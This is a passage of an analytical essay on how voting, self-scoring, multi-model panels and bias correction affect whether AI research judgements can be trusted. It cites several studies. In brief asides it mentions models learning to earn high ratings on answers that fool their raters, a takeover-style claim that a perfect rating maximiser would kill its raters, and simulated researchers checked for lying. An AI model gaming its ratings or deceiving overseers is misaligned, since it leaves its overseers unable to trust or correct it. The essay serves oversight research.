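A developer who can't check answers can't tell from the votes whether this condition holds. A fourth model might be right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.6 on the rest. Its votes would split in the same proportions as the split model's, 90 to 10 on some questions and 60 to 40 on others. The only difference is that on the 60-to-40 questions the fourth model's more common answer is right and the split model's is wrong, so voting would raise the fourth model's accuracy towards 100%.

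### How much voting gains in practice

Voting over repeated attempts can greatly improve accuracy on maths problems. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3.2-1B was right about 27% of the time on one attempt. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts, and further attempts barely changed it. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so voting often failed to pick out a right answer that the model had produced. On easier school problems, voting raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% to 87%, although the model eventually produced a right answer to every problem.

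On more than half of the problems that Llama-3.2-1B got right by voting, fewer than half of its individual answers were right. Its wrong answers were spread over many values, so the right answer could be the most common with, say, 30% of the votes. This can't happen with the split model, because on a yes-or-no question all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Many research judgements also have only two possible answers, such as whether to trust a result or which of two directions to fund.

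*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found almost no benefit from voting on decisions about legal documents. Voting with three answers to an identical request changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models on 30 cases. Varying the request between answers did slightly better on those cases, raising accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but on another 93 cases it lowered accuracy for two of the models, by 1.02 and 0.65 points. Three answers are too few to remove much scatter, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from voting with more answers.

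The study also suggests that asking again is cheap, at least for short answers. Three identical requests to one of the models cost less than one US cent per decision, and three varied requests cost about two cents.

### What remains after a model scores its own answers many times

Models often produce right answers that lose the vote, so another approach is to have the model score each of its answers several times and choose the one with the highest average. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated scoring can help. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition maths, coding and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and then scored them repeatedly.

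The researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong solution and measured how often the wrong one scored at least as high. Call this probability *p*. Each ranking of a pair is either an error, which counts as 1, or not, which counts as 0. The average error is therefore *p*, and it splits into

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the squared bias, because the ideal error rate is 0 and the average is *p*. The second is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. To estimate *p* for each pair, the researchers ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times.

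The main method they tested, SCORPIO, puts solutions in random groups of four, scores each group together and averages the scores over many rounds. With more rounds, the variance kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance dropped by 19% to 28% and the bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and task. By extending the curves, the researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error as computation grows.

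That last estimate is less informative than it looks, because with enough rounds the solution with the higher expected score will almost always win. For nearly every pair, *p* therefore approaches 0 or 1, and the variance *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero. Any remaining error will count almost entirely as bias, even if the error is very small.

The size of the remaining error is better evidence. Across the two models and three kinds of task, the chosen solution's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was right. Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar gap of about 9 points when the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts at each computer task.

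Buvanesh and colleagues' split of error into squared bias and variance also differs from the risk-score example, where bias stays the same however often the developer asks. Suppose a wrong solution outranks a right one with probability 0.3. Their formula gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, but a majority vote over many rankings would remove the whole error. At a probability of 0.7, the variance is still 0.21, but voting would raise the error towards 1. This is why they could observe their measure of bias falling in the early rounds. The variance of a yes-or-no judgement can't be used to tell whether repetition will help, because that depends on whether the error rate is above or below one half.

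These results are compatible with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that scatter makes up a growing share of error as models reason for longer, and can be most of it on long tasks. Their finding mainly concerns single samples, while Buvanesh and colleagues studied the error that remains after averaging. Suppose a model's squared error on a numerical question is 100, of which 80 is scatter and 20 is bias. Averaging 20 independent samples cuts the scatter to 4, so the total falls to 24 and bias makes up 83% of it. With 100 samples, the total is about 21 and bias makes up 96% of it. Repetition is therefore worthwhile when single answers scatter widely, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

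### A wrong answer that repeated scoring could not catch

One of the maths problems from Buvanesh and colleagues asks for the smallest possible value of *xyz*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The two possible values are 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B gave the right answer in 45 of its 128 solutions. In another 67, it assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and answered 576, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

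Repeated scoring did no better when the model read one solution at a time. The researchers had it score one of the wrong solutions 20 times, and it gave 10 out of 10 on 19 of them. When it scored the same solution alongside three others, it gave a 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 cases. In one such comparison, the model identified that the answers disagreed, rechecked the question and found that the numbers only had to be positive.

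Asking a different question exposed the error, which repeating the original question would not have done. A developer could similarly show a model several conflicting research views and ask which is best supported, instead of asking for its own view twenty more times. This doesn't remove all the bias, and comparing more items at once can add some. On the coding problems, scoring eight solutions at once produced more bias than scoring fewer.

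### Voting on unfamiliar but valid work

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested whether models can judge if someone else's working is valid, a task closer to reviewing research. They gave three open-weight models worked solutions to simple linear equations. Some solutions followed the usual steps, while others took valid but unusual ones, such as doubling both sides before solving. The table shows how often each model accepted the working when every step was valid.

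| Model | Usual steps, one answer | Usual steps, seven votes | Unusual steps, one answer | Unusual steps, seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98% | 100% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 100% | 16% | 18% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92% | over 99% | 15% | 12% |

The models behaved much like the split model. Voting removed their few mistakes on familiar solutions, but they still rejected more than 80% of the unfamiliar ones. A laboratory that used such a model to screen research ideas would also wrongly reject sound work in an unusual style, and repeated screening would make the rejections look well supported.

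Mazdarani and Toxtli also report a much larger drop on the easier question of whether the final answer was correct. For GPT-OSS 20B on unusual solutions, both valid and flawed, accuracy fell from 76% with one answer to 32% with seven votes, and the other two models fell by similar amounts. They conclude that voting can make an incorrect judgement more stable, but voting alone can't explain a fall this large. When a vote of seven on a yes-or-no question comes out wrong, at most three of the seven answers were right. If every sample gave a usable answer, at most 61% of the individual samples were right, well below the 76% for the single answer. The single answers used deterministic decoding (as at a temperature of zero), while the votes used a temperature of 0.3. Some of the drop must come from this change or another difference in the procedure.

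Voting did help in one case. After Qwen3-14B was trained further on examples that included unusual solutions, voting raised its accuracy at finding the first wrong step in such solutions from 45% to 82%. The training had presumably corrected much of the model's bias, leaving errors that voting could remove.

### When to overrule the majority

If a majority can be confidently wrong, a developer might look for evidence good enough to overrule it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three sources of such evidence on 150 competition maths questions. Three open-weight models answered each question 16 times, and the majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They tried minimums of five, six, seven and eight.

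More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the outcome. Even when only five of eight new answers had to agree to overrule the original majority, they did so in 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the original majority was wrong, at least five of the new answers repeated its error 31% of the time, and in most other cases the new answers were too divided to overrule it. The right answer appeared among the original 16 responses in only 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, so no method of choosing among those responses could have fixed the rest.

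It worked better to have the model write programs to compute the answer and then run them. Requiring six of eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Ma and Zhang caution that a program can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem, and that they didn't establish that running the programs caused the gain. Still, the result suggests that a different method can find errors that repeating the original one misses, although most research judgements can't be checked by running a program.

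A more accurate model also helped a weaker one. The weakest model's accuracy rose by 14 points when five of eight answers from Qwen3-30B were enough to overrule it, but the combination was no more accurate than Qwen3-30B alone, so the gain wasn't a reason to combine them.

Their figures also show that the level of agreement can help flag wrong answers. When eight further answers from the same model all confirmed the majority answer, it was wrong only about 4% of the time, compared with 22% for majority answers in general. The 4% is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and unanimous support for a wrong answer was rare. It also comes from maths questions that the models mostly answer correctly. Most of the votes were wrong on the valid but unusual solutions that Mazdarani and Toxtli tested, so an agreement threshold based on the maths questions would be unsafe there.

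### What a developer cannot average

The third premise, that the developer can combine the answers, holds for a risk score or a choice among four experiments, but not for a research plan. Two plans from the same model will rarely match closely enough to be counted as the same vote, and half of one plan joined to half of another may be worse than either. The developer could reduce each plan to a label, such as the direction it favours, and count the labels. But this would only settle the direction, and the details would still come from a single plan, possibly the one the developer found most convenient.

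Another option is to have the model merge the plans. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a similar method on coding problems. In each of ten rounds, the model read several of its earlier solutions and wrote an improved one. Accuracy rose from round to round, but increasing the number of solutions per round from 8 to 128 took about 16 times as much computation and lowered the final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the share of solutions that tried to use an unavailable tool rose from 5.8% initially to 40% after ten rounds. A vote would have discarded this mistake because it was rare at the start. Scoring the solutions after every round and dropping the worse half nearly eliminated it, but this again makes the result depend on the model's own judgement.

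A majority vote on each premise of an argument can give a different verdict from a majority vote on its conclusion. Suppose a developer samples five assessments of an argument that a model is safe to deploy, and the argument needs all three of its premises. One assessment rejects only the first premise, another only the second and another only the third, while the remaining two accept all three. Each premise wins by four votes to one, but only two of the five assessments accept the whole argument, so a vote on the conclusion would reject it. The developer has to decide which vote to follow.

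A developer can combine a model's opinions before an irreversible action, but cannot combine outcomes afterwards. For example, an agent could answer 21 times whether to delete a dataset before deleting it, which would take little compute. But a long task contains hundreds of actions, and each one changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next. The developer would need a vote at every step, or would have to run the entire task many times in separate copies of the environment and compare the results. Running copies is practical for a software repair, but not for a six-month research programme that uses most of a laboratory's computing budget, because the laboratory can run it only once.

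## Asking several models instead of one

Because asking one model repeatedly does not remove its bias, a developer could ask several models instead. Companies train their models on different data and with different human raters, so one model may overstate a risk that another understates. Averaging their answers could then remove some of the bias.

### How biases cancel across models

Suppose the true risk score is 58 again, and a developer samples each of four models enough times to get a stable average. The averages are 45, 55, 63 and 69. The models' biases are −13, −3, 5 and 11 points, which add up to zero, so the mean of the four averages is 58. Varying the model, like varying the phrasing of a prompt, turns the bias of each model into scatter across models.

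Now suppose all four models learned about risk from the same research literature, which understates it, and this lowers each model's average by 8 points. The averages become 37, 47, 55 and 61, with a mean of 50. The models disagree as much as before, so the error they share can't be detected from their answers.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used the first kind of cancellation. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their own and one another's responses to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges differed greatly in strictness. Llama 3.3's responses averaged 8.71 when Llama was the judge and 6.90 when GPT-5.2 was. Three models took first place, depending on the judge, and Qwen 2.5 tied for first by its own scores although the full panel ranked it last.

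Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses, which takes no more scoring than using one judge throughout. With five scores per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotation. But they define each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average. As they acknowledge, any bias that all five judges share becomes part of that average, so rotation approximates the panel's opinion with fewer scores but doesn't show that the opinion is right.

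### Why fifteen models can count as fewer than two

Let *σ*² be the variance of one model's error across many questions, and ρ the error correlation between any two models. The variance of the average of *n* models is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

This is the formula for correlated samples from one model, with models in place of samples. Since *n* independent models would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*, the effective number of judges in a correlated panel is

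$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 1.875 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would bring the number closer to 2 but never past it, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation.

| Correlation | 3 models | 15 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
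| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are as useful as fifteen whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer who already has a few models will therefore usually gain more by replacing one with a model that makes different errors than by adding several similar ones.

The formula only covers correlated scatter, where the models tend to err on the same side of the truth on any one question but the side changes between questions. A bias that the whole panel shares has the same direction on every question, and it doesn't appear in the variance or the correlation. If fifteen models all understate every risk by 8 points and otherwise err independently, ρ is zero and the formula gives fifteen effective judges, but their average is still about 8 points too low.

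The next table shows the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the shared bias, calculated with a standard deviation of 13 for each model.

| Models | No shared bias, ρ = 0 | No shared bias, ρ = 0.5 | Shared bias of −8, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 | 233 |
| 3 | 56 | 113 | 177 |
| 15 | 11 | 90 | 154 |
| No limit | 0 | 84.5 | 148.5 |

A larger panel can reduce correlated scatter only to a limit, here half its original size, and does not reduce the shared bias. Over a series of decisions, correlated scatter makes some risk scores too high and others too low, whereas a shared bias makes the developer too confident every time.

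### How often different models make the same mistake

The benefit of a panel therefore depends on how alike models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For the third dataset, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

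For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The actual pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

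More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models, and a shared developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8. On the résumés, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of a shared developer from zero.

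Some of the link with accuracy may come from the questions themselves. An accurate model's few errors will mostly be on questions where one wrong option is especially plausible or the official answer is wrong, and other accurate models will tend to choose the same option. The finding is still a problem for someone relying on a panel, since they most need the models to differ on difficult questions with a plausible wrong answer.

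The matching rate measures how alike two models' wrong answers are when both fail, not how often they fail together, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. The résumé data come closer. Kim and colleagues correlated the models' departures from human ratings, and the correlation averaged about 0.65 for pairs from different developers. Fifteen such models would count as 1.5 independent ones. But 0.65 is probably too high. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model will appear too generous, and their apparent errors will correlate even if the models have nothing in common.

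Shared errors also mislead a developer who has one model check another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer, in place of the official key, to mark the other models' answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked those models' right answers as wrong.

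### A vote that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by asking 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and three others also beat the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

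Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, so a developer who didn't know which was best would have gained almost 10 points by taking the vote instead of picking a model at random. The models also varied widely in accuracy, and the vote gave the weakest, which was right on 58% of questions, as much weight as the strongest.

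For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which the researchers take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. But if 15 models had each guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75<sup>15</sup>, or 98.7%, of the questions. The 98.4% is therefore no evidence that the models had knowledge a better way of combining their answers could have recovered.

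The hardest questions suggest why models fail together. Some referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and some to court rulings too recent for the training data. On others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but the models tended to choose a concrete option. These causes have little to do with which company built the model. The first two also apply to research judgement, since a panel of models has no information about an unpublished experiment unless the prompt describes it.

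### The error that remains in an unlimited panel

A panel of equally accurate models also stops improving at some point. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate where this happens for yes-or-no questions. In their mathematical model, each AI has a hidden score on each question and gets the question wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The score of AI *j* is

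$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

*U* and *ξ*<sub>*j*</sub> are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *U* is the same for all the AIs and represents how easy or misleading the question is, while each AI has its own *ξ*<sub>*j*</sub>. The threshold is set so that each AI is right with probability α.

In an unlimited panel, the individual parts cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever *U* is low enough for more than half of the panel to fail, which happens with probability

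$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a number from the bell curve is below *x*. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible way of combining the answers leaves this much error. For models that are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation of hidden scores | Error of one model | Error of an unlimited panel |
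|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 28% |

Under the jury theorem's assumptions, the error in the last column would be zero. The correlations in this table are between hidden scores, and they are higher than the correlations between errors. For models that are wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of one third between errors.

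The researchers estimated the hidden correlations for 12 models on medical questions. They were about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers and 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same developer. On general-knowledge questions, they were 0.6 to 0.7 for different developers and about 0.8 for the same developer. So choosing models from different developers helped, but most of the correlation remained.

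The gains were correspondingly small. The best panel for the medical questions had five models and got 16.3% of them wrong. A panel of the five most accurate models got 17.0% wrong, about the same as the best of them alone. Picking models mainly because their answers differed didn't work well either, since this brought in weak models. Turkmen and colleagues used the right answers to 80% of the questions to choose the best panel and learn how to combine its answers. Nobody could supply such right answers for research views.

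### When agreement between models is a good sign

The strongest evidence for panels is Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Then a panel made up of Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) tackled the same problem. Each member solved it once, without seeing the 12 solutions or the other members' work. Liu picked the solution whose answer matched the panel's most common answer.

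He compared this with a majority vote among the 12 solutions and with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each method picked a right answer. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition maths problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
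| Majority of the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best of the four verifiers on each set | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Agreement between four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |

The panel was best or tied for best on every benchmark, with no training or known answers. On MATH-500 and GPQA, it clearly beat three of the four verifiers, but its lead over the strongest could be chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small margins there are weak evidence.

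Liu attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. The error correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models in one family and 0.47 for models from different families. These correlations are measured across questions, so they are high even for samples from one model, which are independent only when the question is fixed. By the formula for the effective number of judges, four samples from one model would count as 1.3 independent judges and four models from different families as 1.7. That difference hardly seems enough to explain a gain of 20 points on AIME 2024.

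But the formula is for averaging numbers. In a vote on a maths problem, the right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers differ, as with repeated samples. So it matters how similar the models' wrong answers are, as well as how often the models fail together.

Liu therefore also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. They did so on none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a set of mostly ten-option questions across many subjects. The rate was 4% on a set of olympiad problems, higher than on GPQA, although he describes the problem as near zero in competition maths.

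These rates can look reassuringly low. A developer who relies on agreement needs to know how often a unanimous panel is right:

| Questions | Accuracy when all four models agree |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, the models agreed on 85% of the problems, so a developer could accept those answers and check the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the same policy would accept a wrong answer three times in ten. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was 37%, when guessing would give 25%. That is surprisingly low for models this capable, so the exact figures may depend on how Liu ran them. But his explanation for the unanimous errors on GPQA is plausible. He found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

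Agreement between models is the best sign that an answer is right when the models answer separately, when someone can tell whether two answers match, and when mistakes produce many different wrong answers. For programming problems, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs, even if their code differed. Programs that the whole panel agreed on passed further tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the panel split.

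The panel's members should also be roughly equal in ability. Liu notes that a vote won't beat the best member of a very unequal one, which fits the Colombian result. Many research judgements don't meet these conditions, because they have only two possible answers or because everyone who shares a field's conventions may apply the same wrong one.

### How models that exchange answers can become stuck

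A panel can lose its independence if the models see one another's answers before they decide. Gupta (2026) studied a simple version of this in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*. Sixteen slots each hold a report of the same fact, which has two possible values. At every step, a model reads the reports from three randomly chosen slots, without seeing the original evidence, and writes the value it thinks is right into another randomly chosen slot.

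Gupta first measured how two small OpenAI models respond to wrong reports. The table shows how often each wrote the wrong value in 96 trials.

| Wrong reports among the three | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 |
| 3 | 96 | 90 |

GPT-4.1 mini almost always followed the majority of the three. If a share *x* of the slots is wrong, a reader that follows the majority writes the wrong value with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. At a share of 0.6, this probability is 0.65, so the error tends to spread, while at 0.4 it is 0.35 and the error tends to shrink. With 14 of the 16 slots wrong, the next report will be wrong about 96% of the time. The group can therefore become unanimous on either value, after which nothing in the exchange can change its answer.

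Someone can intervene by checking the original evidence and writing the true value into a random slot. Gupta calculates that, for an exact majority reader, nine checks should bring the expected number of wrong slots below half when 14 of the 16 are wrong at the start. But the group then recovers only 52% of the time, and a 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks. This is more than the number of slots because random checks sometimes hit a slot that is already right. Correcting each slot once would take only 16 writes, and one check would be enough if its result could be written to every slot.

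Gupta also ran the process with the two models, starting with 14 wrong slots and making 12 checks over 128 steps. He compared making the checks early, late or evenly spread, but the differences were too uncertain to show that any schedule was better. With early checks, GPT-4.1 mini's slots ended up all correct in 11 of 18 runs and all wrong in 6. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority less closely, and a calculation from its average behaviour predicted unanimity in 6% of runs, but its slots became unanimous in 15 of 18, including 7 where they agreed on the wrong value.

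The experiment shows that when models share their reports, their agreement can reflect the reports that happened to come first. A developer can avoid this by recording each model's view before it sees the others', and by treating only those first views as separate evidence. The experiment didn't test debate, since the models couldn't offer arguments or look anything up. With only three reports to go on, following the majority was reasonable. Models that discuss a research question might find a flaw that changes their conclusions.

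### What would make AI researchers err differently

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that AIs with the judgement of top human experts would probably be good enough to defer to, even though those experts disagree strongly about AI risk. He adds that the AIs may need to diversify by combining different ways of forming beliefs. For example, one AI might estimate a risk from how often similar safety methods have failed, another from the details of how the method works, and a third from a small experiment. He also mentions having many different AIs check work when no single one is trustworthy enough, though this would be expensive and slow the project down.

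Diversifying in this way should help with errors that come from a particular way of reasoning. For instance, when Ma and Zhang had models write programs, the programs corrected mistakes that further reasoning only repeated. But if one model carries out all three strategies, they all rely on the same factual assumptions. The model has to decide which past failures count as similar, which details matter and how to interpret the experiment. If it wrongly assumes that a safety method is reliable, all three estimates will probably be too low.

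Using models from different developers would change more of these beliefs, though the correlations that Liu and Turkmen and colleagues measured suggest that much would stay the same. Developers train on largely the same published research, and human ratings are another shared influence. A panel of models that had all learned from physicists' ratings in 1880 would have endorsed the luminiferous aether, whichever companies had built them. Differences in evidence seem more promising than differences in style, because an AI that runs an experiment can learn something that no member of the panel believed beforehand, provided it doesn't explain away a surprising result.

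Greenblatt also expects enough AI labour to pursue many strategies in parallel, which avoids the need for a vote because only one has to succeed. This depends on at least one AI choosing the right strategy. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, where 20 firms each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. But if a laboratory had 20 models each select the research ideas they ranked highest, a large share of ideas could likewise be selected by none of them.

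A more speculative proposal for automating alignment research would use simulated researchers. An AI would first imitate a leading human researcher doing three months of work. Many copies of it would then create an AI that imitates six months of the same researcher's work, and repeating this would reach 32 years after seven doublings. If the simulations began to degrade, they could create a diverse population of simulated researchers that were likely to go wrong in slightly different ways. These would look for faults in each other, by questioning each other or by inspecting each other's internal workings for signs of lying, and repair any they found.

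Asking several simulated researchers could catch a fault that only some of them have, but making them differ in the right way is harder. Copies that start from the same model, or imitate the same person, will share the original's errors, and giving them different names or personalities wouldn't necessarily change their research judgement. An error that enters at one doubling also passes to every researcher built from it, so the later population could be large and varied in manner but all make the same mistake.

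The developer would need to vary the things that cause the errors, such as the base model, the researcher each simulation imitates, the evidence it receives and the people who rate its work. Even then, a disagreement between two simulations doesn't show which one is wrong, and some questions of value may have more than one acceptable answer. Settling such disputes by majority vote could lead the developer to change the only simulation that was right.

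## Whether a consistent error can be found and corrected

The steady model scores the proposed model's risk at 45 every time, which is 13 points too low, and asking it again doesn't correct the error. But a developer who knew the size of the error could add 13 to a single score and get the right answer. Similarly, a cook who knows that a kitchen scale always reads 20 grams low can add 20 grams to get the correct weight.

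The main argument for preferring a consistently wrong model is that its developer can find the error and correct for it. This requires an error regular enough to detect from past cases with known answers. The model's error on those cases also has to match its error on the cases that matter. The developer then has to apply the correction, even when they would prefer the uncorrected answer.

### What a correction does to a reading of 45

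If the developer has some older AI models whose true risk has become clear from how they behaved in use, it can ask the steady model to score them and base the correction on how far off those scores are.

| Average error on the older models | Corrected score for the new model | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| −13 | 58 | 0 |
| −5 | 50 | −8 |
| 0 | 45 | −13 |
| +4 | 41 | −17 |
| −30 | 75 | +17 |

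If the steady model is only 5 points low on the older models, the corrected score of 50 is still too low. A developer who holds back any model that scores above 55 would release this one, and would probably trust the 50 more than the original 45 because someone had checked it.

A rough correction is still usually better than none. If the true offset is *b* and the test cases show an offset of *b̂*, the error after correction is *b* − *b̂*. This is smaller than the original error whenever *b̂* has the same sign as *b* and is less than twice as large. Here, correcting for any offset between 0 and −26 measured on the older models brings the score closer to 58.

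Giving the same answer every time doesn't make a model's errors regular in the sense that a correction needs. A model can repeat itself perfectly on each question and still be 20 points low on one, 3 points low on the next and 8 points high on another. Suppose its offsets vary between questions with a standard deviation of τ, and the developer averages the offsets on *k* test cases from the same pool as the question that matters. The expected squared error after correction is

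$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

After correction, the mean squared error is τ² + τ²/*k*. The first term arises because the new question's offset differs from the average, and the second because that average is estimated from only *k* cases. With an average offset of −13, a τ of 5 and ten test cases, the correction cuts the mean squared error from 194 to 27.5. With a τ of 20, the correction only cuts it from 569 to 440. Sampling one question repeatedly doesn't reveal the average offset or τ, so a developer can't infer from a model's stability that its errors are correctable.

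The steady model does need fewer known answers to test, which is an advantage because known answers to research questions are scarce. If it has the same offset on every question, one known answer is enough to reveal it. Ten single readings from the scattered model would leave an uncertainty of about 4 points in its average offset.

Choices are harder to correct than scores. If a model always favours the same wrong option out of four research directions, a developer who discovers this still has to choose among the other three. On a yes-or-no question the developer could reverse the answer, but this only helps where the model is wrong more often than right. The models that Mazdarani and Toxtli tested rejected most valid but unusual working. A developer who knew this could have a person recheck those rejections, but reversing all of them would also let through unusual working that was flawed.

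### Why training on human approval produces regular errors

Models learn some of their errors from the people who rate them. A developer asks raters to score a model's answers, then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Write the rating of an answer of type *x* as

$$r = t(x) + b(x) + e$$

where *t*(*x*) is the score the answer deserves, *b*(*x*) is the error that raters tend to make on answers of that type, and *e* is random error that averages zero. A system that learns to predict ratings with the smallest squared error will converge on *t*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). The random part averages out over many ratings, but the shared part doesn't. If every rater understates the proposed model's risk by 13 points, the average will be 45 however many raters the developer adds.

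Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The best prediction of what people will say includes their mistakes, so a system that learns faithfully from human feedback learns the mistakes too. It will also predict high scores for the cases that fool people. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI which perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the raters. For deciding whether to defer to an AI, the weaker claim that it may share its raters' errors is enough.

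Experiments with mislabelled data seem to be evidence against even the weaker claim. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% even when they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. If networks can tolerate that much mislabelling, biased ratings might reduce accuracy a little and do no further harm.

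Counting the labels makes the result less surprising. If the random labels fall evenly across the ten digits, about 10 of every 100 are right by chance. Together with the clean example, the right digit gets 11 of 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10, so the right digit is still the most common. In general, suppose there are *K* classes and a share *q* of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. The right label is the most common one if

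$$1-q > \frac{q}{K-1}, \quad\text{which means}\quad q < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows, provided the share of wrong labels is below a limit. For ten digits that limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the MNIST mixture are wrong.

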